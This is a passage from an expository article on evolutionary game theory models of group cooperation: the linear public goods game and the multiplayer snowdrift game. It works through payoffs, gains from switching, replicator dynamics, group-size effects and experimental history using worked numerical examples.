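# The linear public goods, multiplayer snowdrift and threshold public goods games

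## Cooperation in groups: payoffs, switching and stability

The linear public goods game, the multiplayer snowdrift game and the threshold public goods game are mathematical models of cooperation in groups. In each game, the members of a group decide separately whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Economists, biologists and physicists use the models to work out when people, animals or microbes will cooperate even though each could benefit without contributing. The games differ in how the shared benefit depends on the number of contributors.

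The linear game describes a shared fund. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives the usual laboratory settings, which go back to experiments by Fehr and Gächter in 2000. Four people receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four put in everything, each ends with 32 tokens. Someone who keeps their 20 while the other three give theirs ends with 44, and someone who gives alone ends with 8. The others' choices affect a member's income, but each token the member contributes still returns only 0.4 tokens to them, so a member who cares only about tokens does best by contributing nothing.

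In the multiplayer snowdrift game, a member's best choice depends on what the others do. Drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow, and one driver with a shovel can free everybody. Each would rather dig than stay stuck, but would like it even better if someone else did the digging. A driver therefore does best to dig only if nobody else will. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008) extended the story from two drivers to a group in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, and they give the example of a student common room that somebody has to clean.

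Other projects need a minimum number of helpers or a minimum sum. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (2018) gives the example of a dam, which protects nobody until it reaches a certain height. A contribution is wasted if too few others help and unnecessary if enough already do, so a member has to judge how likely their own help is to decide whether the group reaches the minimum.

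### Payoffs, gains and equilibria

All three cases fit one format. A group has n players, and each either cooperates (pays to help produce the benefit) or defects (does not pay). The game is symmetric: a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many co-players cooperate, but not on which ones. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, write C_k for the payoff to a cooperator when k of the n−1 co-players cooperate, and D_k for the payoff to a defector with the same co-players. The difference

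G_k = C_k − D_k

is the gain from switching: what a player gains by changing from defection to cooperation while everyone else stays put. The running example from here on is a group of five. Each player then has four co-players, k runs from 0 to 4, and five numbers, G_0 to G_4, hold all the private incentives in the game.

In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) meets the stricter condition that no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. The social optimum is the probability of cooperating that gives the highest average payoff when all players use it, but a population will not necessarily reach it.

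John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in the early 1970s. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) explain in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players are rational. Individuals have strategies, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common.

### The two-player games behind the group games

With two players there are only two gains, G_0 when the co-player defects and G_1 when the co-player cooperates. Their signs distinguish three games.

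In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, which Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, call the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the co-player a benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 2 the payoffs are:

| Own action | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |
| Gain from switching | G_1 = −2 | G_0 = −2 |

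Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the payoff of 1 that each would get if both cooperated. The game is therefore a social dilemma, which loosely means that behaviour that is stable for individuals leaves the group worse off than it could be.

The snowdrift game can use the same b and c. Both drivers get b = 3 if at least one of them digs, and they split the cost c = 2 if both dig.

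| Own action | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |
| Gain from switching | G_1 = −1 | G_0 = +1 |

Zheng and colleagues point out that the order of payoffs in the two-player snowdrift game differs from that in the prisoner's dilemma only in that a lone cooperator does better than a player in a pair of defectors. So if one driver stays in the car, the other's best reply is to dig.

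The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A hunter can stay at their post for the deer, which needs everyone, or run after a hare, which needs nobody. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses these payoffs:

| Own action | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare (defect) | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from switching | G_1 = +1 | G_0 = −3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will hunt hare.

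Peña and Nöldeke summarize the incentives to defect as greed, a reason to defect against a cooperator, and fear, a reason to defect against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the snowdrift game has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

### From one group to a population

To find out which strategy spreads, we need the average gain across all the groups a player might land in. Take a very large, well-mixed population, in which chance alone puts groups together, and let x be the share of cooperators. Each co-player then cooperates with probability x, independently of the rest. Any one arrangement of k cooperators and n−1−k defectors has probability x^k (1−x)^(n−1−k). The number of such arrangements is the binomial coefficient C(n−1, k), the number of ways to pick k people out of n−1. The product of the two is the probability of meeting exactly k cooperators. For a group of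 five it comes to:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if x = 0.2 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 0.1536 | 0.0256 | 0.0016 |
| Probability if x = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |

Weighting each gain by its probability gives the average gain from switching:

g(x) = Σ C(n−1, k) x^k (1−x)^(n−1−k) G_k, summed from k = 0 to n−1.

This is also the average payoff of cooperators, f_C, minus the average payoff of defectors, f_D. Zheng and colleagues get from here to the dynamics in two steps. They start from the rule that cooperators multiply in proportion to how far their payoff exceeds the population average f: dx/dt = x(f_C − f). That average is f = x f_C + (1−x) f_D, so f_C − f equals (1−x)(f_C − f_D). Substituting gives the replicator equation,

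dx/dt = x(1−x)g(x).

The "multiplying" can be biological reproduction, or people imitating those who do better. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, note that x can also stand for a probability of cooperating shared by everyone, in which case the same g(x) gives the direction in which that probability evolves.

### Reading stability from the sign of g

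The share of cooperators rises where g(x) is positive and falls where it is negative. The rest points are x = 0 and x = 1, where one of the two types is missing and so cannot spread, and any point in between where g(x) = 0. An interior rest point is stable if g changes from positive to negative as x increases, because small deviations then die out. If g changes from negative to positive, they grow. At the ends, g(0) = G_0 and g(1) = G_(n−1), so full defection is stable if G_0 is negative, and full cooperation is stable if G_(n−1) is positive. If the gain at an end is zero, stability there depends on the sign of the nearest non-zero gain in the list. In these games the stable rest points are exactly the ESSs.

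For the prisoner's dilemma above, g(x) = −2 everywhere, so cooperation dies out. For the snowdrift game, g(x) = 1 − 2x, so the population settles at half cooperators. The average payoff there is 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone dug. For the stag hunt, g(x) = 4x − 3, which is negative when x is below three quarters and positive when it is above. At exactly three quarters, both actions have the same payoff, so playing stag with that probability is a Nash equilibrium. It is not an ESS, and after a small deviation the population moves to all stag or all hare.

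Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which every extra person multiplies the problem of trust. With Skyrms's payoffs and five hunters who must all stay at their posts, the gain from hunting stag is +1 if all four co-players hunt stag and −3 otherwise, so g(x) = 4x^4 − 3. Stag hunting then spreads only if more than 93% of the population already does it. With a thousand hunters, the required share rises to 99.97%.

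Larger groups can also have more interior rest points than pairs. With two players, g is a straight line and crosses zero at most once, but with n players it is a polynomial of degree n−1 and can cross up to n−1 times. Gokhale and Traulsen report that a three-player game with randomly drawn payoffs has two interior rest points with probability 61/450, or about 14%. There is no general formula for solving g(x) = 0 with more than five players, but Peña and colleagues showed that the signs of G_0, G_1, …, G_(n−1) often determine the number of interior rest points. If the sign never changes along this list, there are none, and if it changes once, there is exactly one. If it changes twice, there are two or none, apart from the borderline case in which g only touches zero.

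*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) studies a fund in which each contribution produces a fixed multiple of what the previous one produced. Suppose there are five players, a contribution costs 1, the first produces 8, and each later one produces half as much as the one before. Each member receives a fifth of the output, so successive contributions are worth 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to each member. Subtracting the cost leaves the contributor with gains of 0.6, −0.2, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9. The sign changes once, from positive to negative, so there is one stable mixture. The binomial sum simplifies to g(x) = 1.6(1 − x/2)^4 − 1, and the mixture has about 22% cooperators.

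Now suppose the first contribution produces only 1 and each later one produces twice as much as the one before. The gains become −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, and the only rest point, just below 50%, is unstable. Llabrés and colleagues identify the case with shrinking returns as a group snowdrift game and the case with growing returns as a group stag hunt. The equation describes an infinite population, but it closely matched their simulations of 12,000 players.

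### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

In the standard games, everyone in a group gets the same benefit but only cooperators bear a cost, so defectors earn more in any mixed group. In the snowdrift and threshold game payoffs listed in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024), a defector earns more than a cooperator in the same group by exactly the cooperator's cost, even when the group misses its threshold and nobody benefits.

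Defection isn't always the better choice, even when defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group. In a group with i cooperators, each cooperator has i−1 cooperating co-players and each defector has i, so comparing their payoffs means comparing C_(i−1) with D_i. A player choosing an action has the same k cooperating co-players either way, and so compares C_k with D_k. Switching to cooperation adds one cooperator, and the player gets a share of any benefit this brings.

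If all five players in the fund with halving returns defect, each earns 0. If one of them switches to cooperation, that player earns 0.6 and the other four earn 1.6 each. The cooperator is now the poorest member of the group but is still better off than before. Switching back would restore equality but lower the player's own payoff by 0.6 and each of the others' by 1.6, which is why Hauert and McAvoy call defection in such a situation an act of spite.

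If 10% of the population cooperates in this game, cooperators earn 0.90 on average and defectors 0.59, although defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group. Hauert and McAvoy recognise this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. Cooperators earn more on average because a player's four co-players all defect about 66% of the time, and in those groups a cooperator gets 0.6 while a defector gets nothing.

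Biologists make the same distinction with the terms weak and strong altruism. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* adopts a definition in which altruism is strong if a non-altruist would lose by converting, and weak otherwise. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* applies this "mutation test", which it credits to Nunney, to simulated self-copying molecules. Molecules that helped a shared metabolism also helped themselves. When faster diffusion mixed the population, they survived, but a system that relied on molecules copying others collapsed. The paper proposes that the difference between weak and strong altruism explains the two outcomes.

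Giving to the laboratory fund is strong altruism. A player who contributes all 20 tokens earns 20 less than a group mate who gives nothing, and 12 less than if they had kept the tokens. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that weak altruism can evolve even in randomly formed groups, but that strong altruism requires altruists to be grouped together more often than they would be by chance.

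## The linear public goods game: every contribution adds the same amount

The four-person laboratory fund is one case of the linear public goods game. In general, each cooperator pays c into the fund, the money grows by the multiplication factor r, and all n members share it equally. The game is linear because every contribution adds the same amount, rc, to the amount shared, however many others have contributed.

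### Payoffs and the limits of the dilemma

Take a player with k cooperating co-players. If the player defects, the fund takes in kc and grows to rkc, so each member receives

D_k = rck/n.

If the player cooperates, the fund takes in k+1 contributions, and the player has paid for one of them:

C_k = rc(k+1)/n − c.

The gain from switching is therefore

G_k = rc/n − c = −c(1 − r/n).

The gain does not depend on k, so it is the same whatever the others do. The ratio r/n is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member receives for every unit that anyone contributes. A contributor gets that fraction of each unit back and loses the rest.

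The game is a dilemma when 1 < r < n. A player loses on balance by contributing if r < n. Each player gets (r−1)c when all contribute and nothing when nobody does, so everyone is better off under full cooperation if r > 1.

In the running example of five players, let c = 1 and r = 3:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, C_k | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
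| Defect, D_k | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gain from switching, G_k | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Each contribution of 1 becomes 3, which is split equally among the five members, so each gets 0.6. The contributor loses 0.4, the other four gain 2.4 between them, and the group gains 2. Every contribution has this effect, so the group's total is highest when everybody contributes, in which case each member earns 2. A lone defector among four cooperators earns 2.4, and a lone cooperator among four defectors earns −0.4.

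When r is below 1 or above n, private and collective interests agree. With r = 0.8, full cooperation leaves each of the five players with −0.2, so contributing is bad for the contributor and for the group. With r = 6, a contributor gets back 1.2 for every 1 paid in, a gain of 0.2 whatever the others do, so full cooperation is the only equilibrium and the best outcome. At r = 5, contributors get back exactly what they paid and have no reason to prefer either action. At r = 1, the fund only moves money from cooperators to defectors.

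### How cooperation dies out

Since the gain is constant, the average gain g(x) is the same constant for every share x of cooperators. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −a x(1−x), with a = c(1 − r/n).

To solve it, follow the ratio of cooperators to defectors, y = x/(1−x). Its rate of change is (dx/dt)/(1−x)², which equals −ay. The ratio therefore decays exponentially, y(t) = y(0)e^(−at), and turning it back into a share gives

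x(t) = x(0)e^(−at) / (1 − x(0) + x(0)e^(−at)).

Whenever r is less than n, a is positive and x falls towards zero from any starting point below 1.

In the running example a = 0.4, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors halves about every 1.7 units of time (how long a unit lasts depends on how quickly people imitate or reproduce). A population that starts with 90% cooperators has 55% at time 5, 14% at time 10 and 0.3% at time 20. Defectors always earn 0.4 more than cooperators, but both types earn less as defectors spread. Between the start and time 10, average earnings fall from 2.16 to 0.34 for defectors and from 1.76 to −0.06 for cooperators.

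Self-interested players who can choose how much to give still give either everything or nothing, because every unit they contribute brings them the same return. They give everything if they get back more than they put in, and nothing if they get back less. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, found the same pattern on regular networks. Investments there evolved to either the minimum or the maximum, although the value of r that separates the two outcomes is below n.

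### One group game or many pairwise games

The linear game is additive, meaning that each payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's choice. Hauert and McAvoy note that in an unstructured population, one round in a group of n is equivalent to every member playing a donation game with each of the n−1 others.

To see this, split up a single contribution. It gives each co-player rc/n and costs the contributor c(1 − r/n) after their own share has come back. Spread that cost evenly over the n−1 co-players. Each pair then plays a donation game with benefit rc/n and cost c(1 − r/n)/(n−1). In the running example the benefit is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4/4 = 0.1:

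| Own action | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Defect | 0.6 | 0 |

A cooperator whose four co-players are two cooperators and two defectors earns 0.5 against each cooperator and −0.1 against each defector, for a total of 0.8, the same as in the group game. The limits on r are also the same, because the benefit of the pairwise game exceeds its cost exactly when r > 1, and the cost is positive exactly when r < n.

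Gokhale and Traulsen also derive a two-player game, but they do so by working out the binomial sums for the average payoffs. In the running example, its payoffs are 2, −0.4, 2.4 and 0, four times the pairwise payoffs above. Against a random co-player, each type earns the same average payoff in this game as in the group game.

Additivity simplifies the analysis because a player's average payoff depends only on the average number of cooperating co-players, not on how that number varies from group to group. In the running example, defectors earn 1.2 on average whether they always meet two cooperators or meet none half the time and four the other half. In the fund with halving returns from the previous section, they would average 2.4 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

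Cooperators can earn more than defectors if sorting groups them with enough other cooperators. If cooperators have k_C cooperating co-players on average and defectors have k_D, cooperators earn 0.6k_C − 0.4 and defectors earn 0.6k_D. Cooperators therefore do better when k_C exceeds k_D by more than two-thirds. When groups form randomly in a very large population, k_C and k_D are equal.

The linear game is convenient, but it leaves out any effect of the group on a player's choice. No contribution is ever decisive or superfluous, and a player who cares only about payoffs doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Greed and fear, the two reasons to defect, are equally strong. The game can't have a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or a minimum share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads by itself. All of this can change when returns accelerate or saturate.

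The equivalence also requires that every pair of group members can interact, which Hauert and McAvoy point out may not be the case in a structured population. For instance, if a person on a network plays a group game with all their neighbours, two of those neighbours may not be linked. A model that allows only pairwise games between linked players then leaves out the effect those two have on each other.

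### From the prisoner's dilemma to the laboratory fund

Researchers were studying prisoner's dilemmas with more than two players by 1966, the date of the earliest study listed in *N-Person Prisoners' Dilemmas*. Much of the general theory dates from 1973. That year, Henry Hamburger proved that group games in which the payoffs for cooperating and defecting both rise linearly with the number of cooperators correspond to prisoner's dilemmas played between every pair of players.

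Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, restates the proof. If the payoff lines for cooperators and defectors are parallel, the pairwise games are "separable", meaning that each choice amounts to a fixed payment to oneself and a fixed payment to the other player. In one of Dawes's examples, a player who cooperates has the experimenter give the other player 6, and a player who defects takes 3 for themselves. Two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 9 while the cooperator gets nothing. Subtracting 3 from every payoff gives a donation game with benefit 6 and cost 3. If the lines are straight but not parallel, the group game still breaks up into pairwise prisoner's dilemmas, but the gain from switching to defection is no longer constant. If the lines are curved, the group game doesn't break up into pairwise games.

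Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, took a broader view. The paper opens with hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Schelling was interested in either-or choices that affect other people, and defined a uniform multi-person prisoner's dilemma by four conditions:

- All players have the same two choices and the same payoffs.
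- One choice is better for a player whatever the others do.
- Everyone is better off the more of the others make the opposite choice.
- There is some number of players, greater than one, who would gain by making that opposite choice together even if nobody else joined them.

The linear game meets all four conditions when r is between 1 and n. Many games with curved payoffs also meet them, including several that Schelling drew. He thought the prisoner's dilemma was less special in large groups than in pairs, because many other payoff curves lead to equilibria that leave everyone worse off than necessary.

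Another line of work began with pollution and overgrazing. *The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) uses the example of car owners deciding whether to buy an anti-pollution device. An owner who doesn't buy one keeps all the money saved, while everyone shares the harm equally. Dawes proved in the 1974 paper that this "commons dilemma" is the same game as the one with straight, parallel payoff lines, so refraining from a public harm has the same payoff structure as contributing to a public good.

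*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) describes a laboratory "take some" game in which three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. Blue earns $1. Red earns $3, but every player, including the one who chose it, pays a fine of $1 for each red chip. If all three players choose blue, each ends up with $1, and if all three choose red, each ends up with nothing. A player who alone chooses red ends up with $2, and one who alone chooses blue ends up with −$1. These are exactly the payoffs of a linear public goods game with n = 3, c = 2 and r = 1.5, in which a blue chip counts as a contribution.

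Experiments on free riding then made the game a standard tool of economics. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) cites work by Marwell and Ames from 1979 onwards among the early studies, and describes the usual design, the voluntary contribution mechanism. It works like the four-person fund, except that players put the tokens they keep into a private account, and the group account can pay out any function G of the total number of tokens in it. In the 1994 experiments, the private account paid one cent per token. If G is a straight line, this is the linear public goods game with an endowment added. The endowment raises every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gain from switching.

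Biologists call the game with the same payoffs the n-player prisoner's dilemma, which Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018) attribute to Hamburger in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*. Luo and colleagues describe a linear benefit as the most common assumption in public goods games. Calling a game linear leaves open some choices that change the results, so anyone writing down a linear game has to state them.

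### Whether contributors share in their own return

In the game described so far, contributors receive part of what their own contribution produces. In an "others-only" version, the benefit goes entirely to the n−1 co-players:

D_k = rck/(n−1) and C_k = rck/(n−1) − c, so G_k = −c.

Contributors now lose their whole payment, so no value of r makes contributing profitable. The dilemma exists for every r above 1. Broom and colleagues list this version as the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma.

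Dawes's "give some" game from the 1980 article is of this kind. Each of five players either keeps $8 from the experimenter or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player ends up with $12 if all give and $8 if all keep. Giving costs a player $8 whatever the others do, because the $12 all goes to the other players.

With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, the two versions compare as follows:

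| | Contributor shares in the return | Return goes to others only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching | −0.4 | −1 |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Lone defector | 2.4 | 3 |
| Lone cooperator | −0.4 | −1 |

Full cooperation yields the same payoff in both versions, but the private cost of cooperating is two and a half times as high in the others-only version. A value of r from one version therefore can't be used in the other without adjustment.

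A game with self-return, cost c and factor r has the same payoffs as an others-only game with cost c(1 − r/n) and factor r(n−1)/(n−r). In the running example, the others-only game has a cost of 0.4 and a factor of 6. A cooperator pays 0.4, and the four co-players receive 2.4 between them, or 0.6 each, as they do in the game with self-return. One paper would therefore report a factor of 3 and another a factor of 6 for games that are identical for the players.

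Which version is more natural usually depends on the case. People who help clean the air breathe it themselves, while a blood donor's gift goes to someone else. Either version works for the analysis, as long as the stated cost and factor belong to the same one.

### What stays fixed as groups grow

A modeller studying the effect of group size has to choose whether to hold r or r/n constant as n changes, and the two choices give opposite impressions of large groups. The table below starts from the running example, with c = 1. Its last column gives the size of the smallest coalition whose members would gain by cooperating while everyone else defects, which is Schelling's fourth condition. Each member of a coalition of i cooperators earns ri/n − 1, so i has to exceed n/r for them to gain.

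| Held fixed | n | r | r/n | Gain from switching | Group's gain per contribution | Smallest coalition that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| r | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 2 | 4 |
| r | 100 | 3 | 0.03 | −0.97 | 2 | 34 |
| r/n | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| r/n | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 59 | 2 |

If r is fixed, cooperation looks hopeless in large groups, because a contribution produces the same total but more people share it, and the contributor gets back almost nothing. If r/n is fixed, the private cost of contributing stays at 0.4 while the benefit to the group grows with its size. Even in a group of a hundred, two cooperators can then each earn more than if neither had contributed.

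A fixed r suits a benefit that people use up or divide, such as a catch of fish, while a fixed r/n suits one that each person can enjoy in full regardless of how many others do. In Schelling's lighthouse example, if the lighthouse's value to each shipowner doesn't depend on how many ships use it, the number of owners needed to make it worth paying for stays the same however many free riders there are. When the proportion of cooperators matters instead, as perhaps with ships that carry emergency equipment, the required number grows with the group. This also happens in the linear game with fixed r, where the coalition has to include more than a fraction 1/r of the members.

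The claim that dilemmas get worse as groups grow often depends on holding r fixed. In Dawes's commons dilemma game, the benefit of defecting and the total harm it causes stay fixed as more people share the harm, so each defector bears less of it.

David Messick's model of joining a union, which Dawes also discusses, has the same scaling, although the workers don't divide the prize. Each of N workers can pay c to join. If the union succeeds, every worker receives a prize P, including those who never joined, and the probability of success is the fraction of workers who join. One more member raises that probability by 1/N, so joining benefits a worker only if P/N exceeds c. This is a linear game with r = P/c. As the workforce grows, the prize stays the same for each worker, but joining has less effect on the chance of success.

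Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that dilemmas of this kind don't necessarily get worse with size. They argued that the probability of falling short by any given number of contributions should be unrelated to group size, unless one assumes something about how people form their estimates. Dawes replied with the example of elections, where a candidate for city council is more likely to lose by three votes than a candidate for governor, so a single vote matters less in the larger electorate. This defends the assumption of a fixed r for unions and elections, but not for a lighthouse.

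Experimenters who compare groups of different sizes must also choose how payoffs change with group size. Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975), in *Group Size and Cooperation*, set the payoffs so that players in groups of three and seven faced alternatives with the same expected monetary values. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied group size and marginal per capita return separately, and attributed the weaker performance of larger groups to a falling return rather than to group size itself.

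Isaac, Walker and Williams later extended the comparison to groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. With the marginal per capita return held at 0.3, full cooperation would multiply everyone's tokens by r = 1.2 in a group of 4 and by r = 30 in a group of 100. They also used a return of 0.03, but only with 40 players, where r is again 1.2. With four players, r would have been 0.12, and contributing would have destroyed most of the money contributed.

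Most of these sessions rewarded students with course credit, and the conversion from earnings to credit also changed the stakes. The experimenters rescaled each student's earnings so that the lowest possible result earned 0 points and the highest earned 3, whatever the group size. With equal endowments and a return of 0.3, contributing everything in every round would reduce a student's credit by about 1.3 points in a group of four but only 0.07 points in a group of a hundred. The amount of credit at stake therefore differed even though the ratio of private benefit to private cost was the same in both groups. This difference matters when interpreting the experimenters' finding that groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than smaller ones.

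When r is fixed and group sizes vary within a population, the game can be a social dilemma in some groups but not in others. With r = 3, a player in a group of two gains by contributing, because each member gets back 1.5 for every 1 contributed. Broom and colleagues therefore count the game as a social dilemma at all group sizes only if it is one for pairs, which requires r < 2. They also found that more variable group sizes favour cooperation in public goods games without a threshold. The return on a contribution, r/n, suggests why. If half the players are in groups of two and half in groups of eight, the average group size a player experiences is five, but the average return is (1.5 + 0.375)/2 = 0.94, compared with 0.6 if every group has five members. The average net gain from contributing rises from −0.4 to −0.06. If r/n were fixed instead, the variation would make no difference.

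Papers also differ in what they mean by "marginal per capita return". Isaac and colleagues define it as the benefit a player gets from moving one token to the group account, divided by what the token would have earned in the private account. This ratio is r/n. Hauert and McAvoy use the same name for r itself. Their main numerical example has n = 8 and r = 5, so the marginal per capita return is 5 by their definition and 0.625 by that of Isaac and colleagues. In a linear dilemma r is always above 1 and r/n is always below 1, so readers can tell which definition a paper uses by checking whether the value is above 1.

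## The multiplayer snowdrift game: one contributor is enough and the cost is shared

In the snowdrift game, only the first contribution adds to what the group receives, whereas in the linear game every contribution adds the same amount. Once one driver decides to clear the road, everyone will get home, and a second driver who shovels only reduces the first driver's work.

### Payoffs and gains

Every member of the group receives a benefit b if at least one of them works. The whole job costs c, and those who work split this cost equally. (In the linear game, c was what each contributor paid.) For a player with k cooperating co-players, the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues use are

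C_k = b − c/(k+1),

D_k = b if k is at least 1, and D_0 = 0.

The gain from switching to cooperation is therefore G_0 = b − c when nobody else works, and G_k = −c/(k+1) when somebody does. In the running example of five players, let b = 1 and c = 0.5, so that the cost-to-benefit ratio ρ = c/b is 0.5:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, C_k | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
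| Defect, D_k | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from switching, G_k | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.167 | −0.125 | −0.1 |

The first worker loses 0.5 and gives everyone in the group 1, so the group's total rises from 0 to 4.5. It stays at 4.5 however many others join, because they only redistribute the cost. A second worker loses 0.25, which is what the first worker saves. In general, a player who joins k workers loses c/(k+1), and those k workers together save the same amount.

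If c is smaller than b, the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, so by the sign rule from the first section the population has one stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. If c is larger than b, a player does better to defect even when all the co-players defect. With c = 2, for example, the gains are −1, −1, −0.67, −0.5 and −0.4. Defection is then the best choice whatever the others do, yet full cooperation would give each player 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one until c reaches nb, here 5, above which the job costs more than it is worth to the whole group.

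### The equilibrium, step by step

To find the stable mixture, we compare the average payoffs of the two types when a share x of the population cooperates. A defector misses the benefit only if all n−1 co-players defect too, so

f_D = b[1 − (1−x)^(n−1)].

A cooperator always receives b and pays c/(k+1), which averages

c Σ C(n−1, k) x^k (1−x)^(n−1−k) / (k+1), summed from k = 0 to n−1.

The fraction C(n−1, k)/(k+1) equals C(n, k+1)/n. Substituting this turns the sum into 1/(nx) times the probability that a random group of n contains at least one cooperator. That probability is 1 − (1−x)^n, and so

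f_C = b − c[1 − (1−x)^n]/(nx).

The cost term is the average total cost per group, c[1 − (1−x)^n], divided by the average number of cooperators per group, nx.

Subtracting gives the average gain from switching:

g(x) = b(1−x)^(n−1) − c[1 − (1−x)^n]/(nx).

Chan, Yin and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of cooperation in well-mixed N-person snowdrift games*, describe the equilibrium as a balance between the risk in refusing to work and the cost of contributing. The risk is the first term, a defector's chance of being in a group where nobody works, multiplied by the benefit lost. Setting g(x) to zero, multiplying by nx/b and rearranging gives the equation of Zheng and colleagues:

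ρ(1−x)^n + nx(1−x)^(n−1) = ρ.

The root x = 0 comes from multiplying by x and can be ignored. For pairs, the remaining root is x* = (1−ρ)/(1−ρ/2). For the two drivers in the first section, with b = 3 and c = 2, x* is again one half.

In the equation, nx(1−x)^(n−1) is the probability that a group has exactly one worker, and 1 − (1−x)^n is the probability that it has at least one. At equilibrium, ρ is therefore the proportion of finished jobs that one person did alone. This proportion falls steadily from 1 to 0 as cooperation becomes more common, so there is exactly one interior equilibrium for every ρ between 0 and 1.

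With five players and ρ = 0.5, the equation gives x* ≈ 0.26. Nobody works in about 22% of groups, one player works alone in 39%, and two or more share the work in the other 39%. A defector has a 30% chance of missing the benefit of 1, so its expected loss is 0.30. A cooperator's share of the cost also averages 0.30, so neither type does better.

Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, give the average payoff of the population as

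(b − c/n)[1 − (1−x)^n].

The average payoff rises with x because more cooperators make failure rarer without adding to the group's cost. The social optimum is therefore x = 1, where the average payoff in the example is 0.90b, but the population settles at an average payoff of about 0.70b.

A group could also reach 0.90b with a single worker. The one-round game has five equilibria in which one player works and the other four defect, but the players need a way to choose the worker. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, suggest a lottery. Before anyone chooses, all players would prefer a binding agreement to draw the worker from the whole group over relying on volunteers. Fontanari and Santos note that the order of moves can also determine who works. If two drivers choose one after the other, one digs and the other waits in the stable outcomes.

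Zheng and colleagues checked their equation by simulating 2,000 players. Each player compared their payoff from one random group with another player's payoff from a second random group. If the other player's payoff was higher, they copied that player with a probability proportional to the difference. The simulation matched the equation for groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Fontanari and Santos find this somewhat surprising, since the equation uses average payoffs and the players compared payoffs from single rounds. The two agree because chance differences in payoff cancel out under this copying rule. When a cooperator meets a defector, the expected flow towards cooperation minus the expected flow away from it is proportional to the average payoff difference, however much individual payoffs vary. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) also derives the replicator equation from imitation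 for games with any number of players, including this one.

### Large groups

The next table keeps b = 1 and c = 0.5 and changes only the size of the group.

| Group size, n | Share of cooperators, x* | Workers per group, nx* | Groups where nobody works | Average payoff | Payoff at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 11% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 1.30 | 22% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
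| 10 | 0.128 | 1.28 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
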